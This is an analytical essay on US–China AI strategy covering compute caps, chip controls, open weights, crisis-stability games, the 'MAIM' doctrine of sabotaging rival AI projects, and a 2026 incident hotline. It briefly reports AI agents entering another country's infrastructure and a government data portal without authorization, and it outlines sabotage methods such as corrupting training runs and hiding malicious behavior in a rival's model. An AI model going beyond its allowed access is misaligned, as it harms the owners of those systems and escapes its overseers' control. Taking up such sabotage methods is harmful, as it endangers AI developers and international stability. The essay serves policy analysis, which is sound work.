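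Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company develops a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. The two countries then agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, and China may receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. The United States accepts limits despite its lead because of the threat, which is a dangerous way to reach an arms control agreement.

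### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

AI capabilities can keep growing under a cap on compute because algorithms improve. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Egan reports, in about 19 months a training run of 10^26 operations would match a run the size of Grok 4's that used today's methods.

The 1972 limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles had a similar weakness. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that both sides kept to the agreed numbers and then began a more expensive race to build better weapons. The United States invested heavily in accuracy, stealth and speed, with new missiles such as the MX and Trident D-5, and the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20 against Western Europe. The episode shows that a rival can obey a numerical cap and still race, but it does not show that the agreement was a mistake, because nobody knows how many missiles the two would have built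 without it.

In AI, a race in quality would also be harder to observe, because a government can photograph a new data center but not a better training method. The cap might therefore replace a race that both sides can partly observe with one that neither can, and worsen the uncertainty that Kreps considers the main source of danger.

Drafters can respond by lowering the cap and limiting research. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of runs down to 10^22, and restrict research into algorithms. At the same rate of progress, it would take about six years before a run at the 10^24 limit could match one the size of Grok 4's. If the research restrictions halved that rate, it would take about 12 years.

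The treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions, because a few people can develop a new method without building anything an inspector could find. They would still need chips to test whether it works at scale, so the cap should also slow research somewhat. A low cap can probably delay dangerous capabilities by years, but it would ban most of what the leading AI companies now do.

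### When uncertainty favors cooperation

Nobody knows who would win a race to much more powerful AI, and that may be a reason to avoid one. Suppose winning is worth +10 to a state, losing is worth −10, and the danger of the race itself subtracts 5 either way. A verified limit on both sides is worth 0. The state should prefer the race only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 75%, and two rivals who agree about the odds cannot both think that.

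*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium between two self-interested states, cites earlier work that similarly found a moratorium to be stable in more cases when the players are less sure who is ahead. Vaynman and Volpe also expect leads in AI to be brief and hard to measure, which should discourage a state from gambling on one.

Kreps seems to reach the opposite conclusion because she is concerned with a different kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about who would win makes the race less attractive, while uncertainty about what a rival is doing makes it more frightening to hold back. Inspections are useful because they can reduce uncertainty about a rival's activities without settling who would win.

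The argument fails if leaders are overconfident. If each government thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, both will race, although at least one must be wrong. The argument also weakens as one side pulls clearly ahead, so an agreement may be easier to reach before the outcome looks settled. The moratorium model has only two players, who choose once between racing and stopping, but real governments can change course every month, and several others may join the race.

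### Models that already exist

A cap on training applies only to new models. Inspectors can watch a government destroy surplus missiles, but they cannot confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model. Saved weights will still work after the chips that trained them wear out, as long as someone has about a dozen newer chips to run them.

Limits on AI can stop growth more easily than they can reverse it. Suppose governments agree to cap training runs at 10^26 operations and decide two years later that 10^25 would have been safer. They can ban new runs above the lower limit and forbid large data centers from running models already trained above it, but they cannot eliminate those models.

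An effective cap on training would make existing model weights more valuable. A lead normally fades within months because competitors train something better. If a treaty stops them, the best model from before the cap stays the best for as long as the treaty holds, and its owner keeps the advantage. The other side would have a strong motive to steal the weights. It might instead demand a copy as a condition of signing, and nobody could take that copy back if the agreement later collapsed.

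Negotiations could also prompt developers to rush to train models before a cap took effect. If the cap began six months after governments announced it, a developer with 100,000 H100s would have time for about 6×10^26 operations, more than were used to train Grok 4, and the resulting model would remain legal. To avoid rewarding this rush, governments could freeze large runs from the day of the announcement and negotiate the details afterward. The freeze would have to start before the inspection system was ready, so at first each side would depend on satellites, spies and the other's assurances.

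### One-sided denial of chips

The United States already limits China's compute without an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg think this is the only approach that can work, because an authoritarian state will not obey a treaty that holds back its best AI. They cite estimates that the West's advantages in chips and chipmaking tools have a half-life of five to ten years. If a rival has too few chips to win, it may decide that racing is pointless, and the leader can take more care.

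There is little sign that the United States has used its lead to slow down. Compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it did not level off after the country imposed its chip controls in October 2022, as American companies were still competing with each other.

Denial also gives the weaker side a reason to build. According to Acton, Nikita Khrushchev was content with a small force of long-range nuclear weapons until early 1962, when he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. This was part of why he sent missiles to Cuba and authorized a major build-up. Export controls are much less threatening than a plan for nuclear war, but China does learn from them that the United States intends to keep it behind. Ferguson argues that China now has a self-sustaining AI industry despite the controls.

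As China builds its own chip supply chain, later agreements become harder to verify. Brundage warns that a split between American and Chinese chip supply would complicate tracking and give the two countries less reason to negotiate. Officials could no longer rely on a few companies in friendly countries for most of the records needed to track chips.

Export controls would be more stabilizing if China could get the chips by accepting limits. Ferguson mentions proposals to lift the controls in exchange for a safety treaty, and considers them unwise because he thinks nobody could verify the treaty. But controls that the United States will never lift give China no reason to sign one. They probably both slow China down and intensify its effort to catch up, and the second effect will matter more as Chinese chips improve.

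### Open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the company or country ahead of it has less to gain from its lead. If anyone can download a model four months behind the best one, the winner of the race has an exclusive advantage for about four months, and losing is less frightening. Kreps adds that open models make misjudgments less likely by giving rivals a shared technical baseline that outsiders can examine.

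Dodge and Hochberg regard this effect as an attack on American companies. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. If investors expect free copies of every advance, they may be less willing to pay for the next one. So far they have kept investing, and the computing capacity of the largest data center has continued to double about every seven months. Cheap competition may even push the leading companies to move faster, because a model earns most of its money before the open version arrives.

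The calming effect of open-weight releases also depends on the belief that a four-month lead is short. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, four months could be enough for the leader to get permanently ahead, and the releases would do little to discourage the race.

Publishing weights also brings in more competitors. Ferguson expects many second-tier powers to combine open models with cheap drones. A limit agreed by two governments becomes less valuable if a third can download a model and train it further. The draft treaty's low threshold would cover some of that training, but the downloaded models would stay in use.

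Brundage suggests requiring developers to assess how much danger an open release adds to what people can already do. Holding back only the releases that add a lot of danger would preserve much of the calming effect, since a rival could still download models close to the frontier. But the most valuable skills are often the dangerous ones. A model that programs well enough to narrow a competitor's lead may also be able to find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

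## Crisis stability: whether either side gains by acting first

Governments have months or years to change course in an arms race, but may have only days in a crisis. Each side also has to consider how badly off it would be if the other acted first. The crisis is stable if neither side would gain by acting first.

Nuclear missiles can make a crisis unstable because a state that expects an attack has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed in their silos. AI chips give their owner less reason to act early, because a country whose data center is bombed can still bomb one in return. But a government may have other reasons to hurry, depending on what action it is considering.

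### Four first moves

A state that destroys its rival's clusters can set back the rival's computing power by a year or more. It gains most from surprise, because a rival with a few days' warning can copy its weights abroad, arrange to borrow other chips and put its air defenses on alert. But the attacker's own clusters remain exposed to retaliation unless the rival needed its AI to organize a counterattack or decides not to launch one.

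Sabotaging a training run is quieter than an open attack, but it has to happen before the developer copies the finished weights. An intruder could corrupt the training data, alter the code so that the model learns badly, or damage the cooling system. A large cluster can finish a run in about a month, and the intruder may lose access sooner if the operator repairs the flaw that let them in, which is more likely in a crisis. A developer that notices the sabotage at once can return to its last saved snapshot and lose a few hours of work, but one that notices after ten days loses all ten and has to find the fault. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the research institute IAPS, Delaney adds that a state could hide malicious behavior in a rival's model, or claim to have done so, and the rival might then not trust the model with military work.

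A thief who wants weights has little reason to wait for a crisis, because guards and engineers are more watchful then. An earlier theft could make a crisis safer or more dangerous. A state that has secretly caught up by stealing its rival's weights has less to fear from the rival's lead, so it has less reason to attack. But it could also gain more from attacking, because if it bombed the rival's clusters, it might be the only party able to run the model at scale.

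An owner who fears losing the weights can scatter copies or publish the weights. Copying the file takes only minutes over a fast link, so the owner can wait until late in a crisis, but must act before an attacker cuts the cables. Scattering copies makes the weights harder to destroy but easier to steal. Publishing them leaves a rival with no reason to steal them and ensures that an attack on the owner cannot eliminate the model. However, the owner permanently loses exclusive control, and criminals get the model too. A rival with a spy inside the network might also mistake a hurried effort to save the weights for preparation for war. Owners can avoid most of these problems by making encrypted backups in peacetime.

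Sabotage creates the strongest pressure to act early, because it has to happen before the training run ends. Theft creates the least pressure during a crisis itself. A well-prepared owner should never need to publish its model weights.

### A game with two sides

A simple game shows how fear of an attack can cause one. Each side chooses whether to wait or strike without knowing the other's choice. The scores below are illustrative and apply to one side.

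| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 10 | 0 |
| **It strikes** | 6 | 3 |

Both sides do best if both wait. Striking a rival that was waiting is worth less, because even a successful attacker loses trade and risks a wider war. If *p* is the chance that the rival strikes, the expected scores are:

waiting = 10 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 10 − 10p

striking = 6 × (1 − p) + 3 × p = 6 − 3p

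Waiting is better as long as *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. Above that, a side will start a war because it fears one, even though neither side wants it.

Suppose both sides make backups and store spare chips. Being struck then does less harm, so its score rises from 0 to 4, and a first strike achieves less, so its score falls from 6 to 5. If p is the probability that the rival strikes, waiting is worth 10 − 6p and striking is worth 5 − 2p. Waiting is better whatever the rival does, since even a side certain of being attacked would score 4 by waiting and 3 by striking.

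Most of this improvement comes from the victim's ability to recover. If backups lowered the value of a first strike but didn't help the victim recover, the critical chance would rise from 57% to only 63%. The result also depends on the score of 3 for a mutual attack, which backups might improve too. If that score rose to 5, waiting would be better only while *p* was below 83%, which is still much safer than the original 57%.

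A side that expects to fall behind permanently is more dangerous. Suppose mutual waiting is worth only 6 to it, with the other scores as in the table. Waiting is then worth 6 − 6p and striking 6 − 3p, so it will strike if it sees any chance of being attacked. Its rival can work this out and may conclude that an attack is more than 57% likely. The rival then has a reason to strike too, even though it expected to do well in peace.

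Backups and spare chips help here too. With the improved scores, the side falling behind gets 6 − 2p by waiting and 5 − 2p by striking, so it should always wait. But if it expects to be completely dominated, so that peace is worth only 2, it will strike even if it is sure its rival would not. Backups can't remove that motive, so the side that is behind needs some reason to expect a better future, such as a share of the benefits or confidence that its rival will not get too far ahead.

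### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategy for this problem is to threaten the leading AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would endanger every other state. Its owner could use it to dominate rivals, or could lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project to build one before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would dare bid openly for dominance. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

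*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) presents MAIM partly as a description of existing relations between states and partly as something to strengthen. It points to data centers too large and hot to bury easily, lax security at most laboratories, and fragile supply chains for the best chips. Addressing all these weaknesses would take much time and effort and make a developer less competitive.

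The threat works through an escalation ladder, in which a state starts with mild measures and moves to harsher ones if the rival ignores them. Delaney's version begins with cyberattacks on training runs, followed by sabotage that nobody admits to, such as paying local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage power connections. The later steps are assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and finally nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

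The strategy is demanding for both sides. A state has to detect a dangerous project in time to stop it and be able to do lasting damage. The rival has to believe the threat and know roughly what would trigger it. It also has to believe that slowing down will spare it, since a state that expects sabotage either way has no reason to hold back. If sabotage happens, the victim has to negotiate instead of going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss these triggers in advance and add inspections over time.

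Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage:

- a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence
- if so, a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months
- if both are true, a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war

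Multiplying these gives about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). The figures are one researcher's judgment, and changing them by a few points would not matter much. They are mainly useful for showing that MAIM can fail at several steps, even if each one is judged more likely than not to hold.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. That standoff depended on weapons that would survive an attack, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects that would not. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr concludes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because it makes routine the first strikes that nuclear deterrence ruled out.

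Mazarr is right about the weapons, but nuclear deterrence also required each side's cities to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that kept them exposed by tightly limiting missile defenses. In MAIM, AI projects take the place of the cities. The problem with this analogy is that destroying a city does nothing to protect the attacker, whereas destroying an AI project removes a competitor, so each side would be better off without the other's project.

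Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force, where the attacker acts before the danger exists. They also say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. Iran is a closer comparison for MAIM's purpose than the Cold War, but a less reassuring one, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and China could. Anonymous sabotage is also hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder, because a rival that blames its own engineers for the failure will not learn from a cyberattack that it has crossed China's line.

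The need for vulnerability conflicts with protecting model weights. Delaney notes that someone who favors MAIM might advise developers against the highest security level, so that rivals can watch their projects and disrupt them by cyberattack instead of missiles. But an intruder who can reach a training run to spoil it can often copy the weights as well, and lower security could let other intruders do the same. Delaney's suggestion with fewer drawbacks is to build data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

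In the game, MAIM deliberately keeps the score low for a side that is struck. Its supporters accept this because they think it prevents the worst case, in which one side is heading for complete dominance and the other believes it has nothing to lose. Governments might try to get both benefits by protecting backups and the chips that serve customers while leaving the largest training sites exposed. That division would be hard to maintain because operators can move chips between training and serving customers, and a project that automates AI research also needs a great deal of computing power to run its finished models.

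### Objections and replies

#### Hidden progress

A threat to stop a project is useless if the project goes undetected. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and worry more that a state might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is close to success.

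Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would reduce it. Delaney gives them some support, arguing that China would probably notice most developments because it has strong intelligence services, American laboratories are poorly protected, and AI progress has been fairly steady. But Delaney points out that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see the research and misjudge its importance.

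The reply explains why states might attack each other anyway, but it does not show that announcing the threat makes them safer. A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects faces more pressure to act on doubtful evidence than one that has not.

#### Red lines

Rehman and colleagues also see no obvious point at which an attack would be justified, because AI research becomes more automated gradually, whereas a missile launch is a single event. Delaney describes how the side that is ahead could exploit this by enlarging its clusters and training runs slowly, so that no single step seems worth a war.

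Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research and development that runs without people, not research in which AI only helps. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries, where Russia is restrained even though it does not know exactly what would get a jet shot down.

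A vague threat works best when the forbidden act is clearly separate from normal activity. A power company does not take down a foreign grid by accident, but an AI company automates more of its own research every year for ordinary commercial reasons, and it could cross a rival's line without knowing the line existed. Delaney and the authors both suggest that mild early sabotage could serve as a warning, but the victim would have to understand who was behind it and why.

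David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to set the red line much earlier, at a stage that looks even more like ordinary research.

#### Cost and recovery

The RAND commentary argues that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because the state would lose its AI program whether it gave in or was sabotaged. If the two losses are about equal, it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money on defenses instead of research, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

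Sabotage may also do less damage than its supporters expect. Suppose an attacker destroys a cluster of 100,000 H100s on day 28 of a 29-day run. If the owner has a recent snapshot elsewhere and can borrow a similar cluster, it only has to move the run and finish the last day. To cause a six-month delay, the attacker would also have to disable the replacement clusters. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure, because the largest clusters are few and easy to damage, and defending or burying them would take time that China could use to catch up.

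#### Copied weights

No attack on data centers can reach a copy of the weights on a drive in a vault. Even the nuclear explosions at the top of Delaney's ladder would mainly destroy the machines that run the model. The best answer for supporters of MAIM is that a state should act during development, before there is a finished model to copy. A state that acts later can still destroy chips to limit how widely its rival uses the model, but it cannot prevent uses that need only a dozen or two chips.

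Timing is the weakest part of the strategy, because a state that acts early has poor evidence, and by the time it has good evidence the weights may already be out of reach. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives a different reason for doubt. The United States and China are only months apart in AI, so neither may get far enough ahead to make sabotage worth the risk. Delaney's later essay suggests that China could also keep up by stealing American weights, although it might have too few chips to benefit fully.

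### Resilience instead of threats

Under Mazarr's alternative, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. The United States would also disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare power grids, hospitals and other services to withstand AI-enabled attacks. An attacker would then gain little from a first strike and could expect retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly proposes making AI systems and infrastructure resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

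These plans change the game in the same way that backups and spare chips do. The promise not to attack is their weakest element, because nobody can inspect a rival's networks for malicious software that the rival has planted but not yet used. Resilience depends less on trust, since good backups make a state safer even if its rival is lying.

The choice between MAIM and resilience depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to arrive in thousands of small steps, at different times in different fields, with many advances taking years to have practical effects. No state would then face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Mazarr concedes that such a clear threshold would change the situation, and resilience would do little to reassure a state that thought it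 was about to be permanently dominated. But if progress is gradual, threatening sabotage would create a risk of war that the technology itself did not.

The two approaches also conflict. Mazarr would have the United States harden its data centers to calm a crisis, while Hendrycks and Khoja would see a heavily hardened project as evidence of hostile intentions. If two governments followed different doctrines, each could frighten the other while believing it was acting cautiously. They would at least need to discuss what such measures meant.

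### The US–China incident channel

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Their accounts match closely, though the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence".

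According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American technology to China because the United States was ahead by at least a year.

The channel was still being set up in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that either country could use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an Azerbaijani article based on the official text, says more narrowly that each country would use it to report serious incidents with its own models. Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

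Important details of the hotline were still undecided just before the leaders met again. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked who would answer at each end and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a cyberattack that used AI, or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gave the example of AI agents getting into the other country's sensitive infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had already gotten into an Australian government data portal. He thought a hotline would help but could not see how either government would prove that it had not ordered an attack.

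In a separate military effort, American and Chinese defense officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on November 2 and 3, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The article also reports that Beijing suspended an existing hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little. A government that cuts off contact to express anger will lose it when it is most useful. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular conversations well before an emergency, which would give officials some practice and perhaps make the conversations harder to stop.

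### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, but announced no treaty or major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". That phrase describes friendly relations in general and has little to do with first strikes.

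The most specific result concerned human control. Bessent said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a broader Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times.

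Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the summit itself he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he also told the press that "whoever wins SI wins", a belief that would give any leader who held it a strong reason to fear coming second.

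The summit therefore did little to change the incentives to act first. Requiring human involvement could prevent an AI system from starting a war by itself, but presidents and generals could still order any of the four first moves. The leaders announced no commitment to leave each other's data centers alone. The incident channel could still help with accidents. The leaders are next expected to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them another chance to define the channel's scope.

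### What notification can and cannot do

Suppose Chinese officials discover an American company's AI agents inside a power grid's network and think there is a 60% chance that an attack is beginning. In the original game, that is just above the 57% at which striking becomes better than waiting. American officials then call to say that the agents are out of control and nobody ordered the intrusion.

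An attacker might say the same thing. If American officials would make this call in 90% of accidents and 60% of real attacks, the Chinese estimate should fall to 50%:

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.5

The call is much more persuasive if it includes something the other side can check. American officials could list the accounts the agents are using and shut them down while Chinese engineers watch the traffic stop. An attacker would rarely do this, because it would end the attack. If only 10% of attackers would do this, the estimate falls to 14%. That would be low enough to calm a government that is content with the peace, but not one that expects to fall permanently behind and has no backups. In the game, any remaining fear makes such a government strike.

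Governments could also use the channel to give warning before doing something that might cause alarm, such as moving weights to emergency backups or starting a very large training run. The other side would then be less alarmed if it detected the activity.

Notification is much less useful for stolen weights. Copying leaves the owner's file in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief will not report it. If American officials suspect China and call Beijing, they will learn nothing, because Beijing will deny the theft whether or not China has the file. Later evidence may also be ambiguous, since a Chinese model that behaves much like an American one could be a stolen copy or a separate model trained on the American model's answers.

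The channel could help if criminals stole a model and the owner found out. Both governments would then want banks and utilities to prepare for attacks that use the model. But the owner's government might hesitate to report the theft, because a rival would learn from the report that security was poor and that a copy might be for sale. An agreement that defines a stolen model as an incident would make silence harder to justify, but undetected thefts would still go unreported.

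A government that suspects a theft of model weights has more time than one that sees missiles on a radar screen. It still has its model and its chips, and attacking the suspected thief would not get the stolen copy back. It can spend a week investigating before deciding how to respond.
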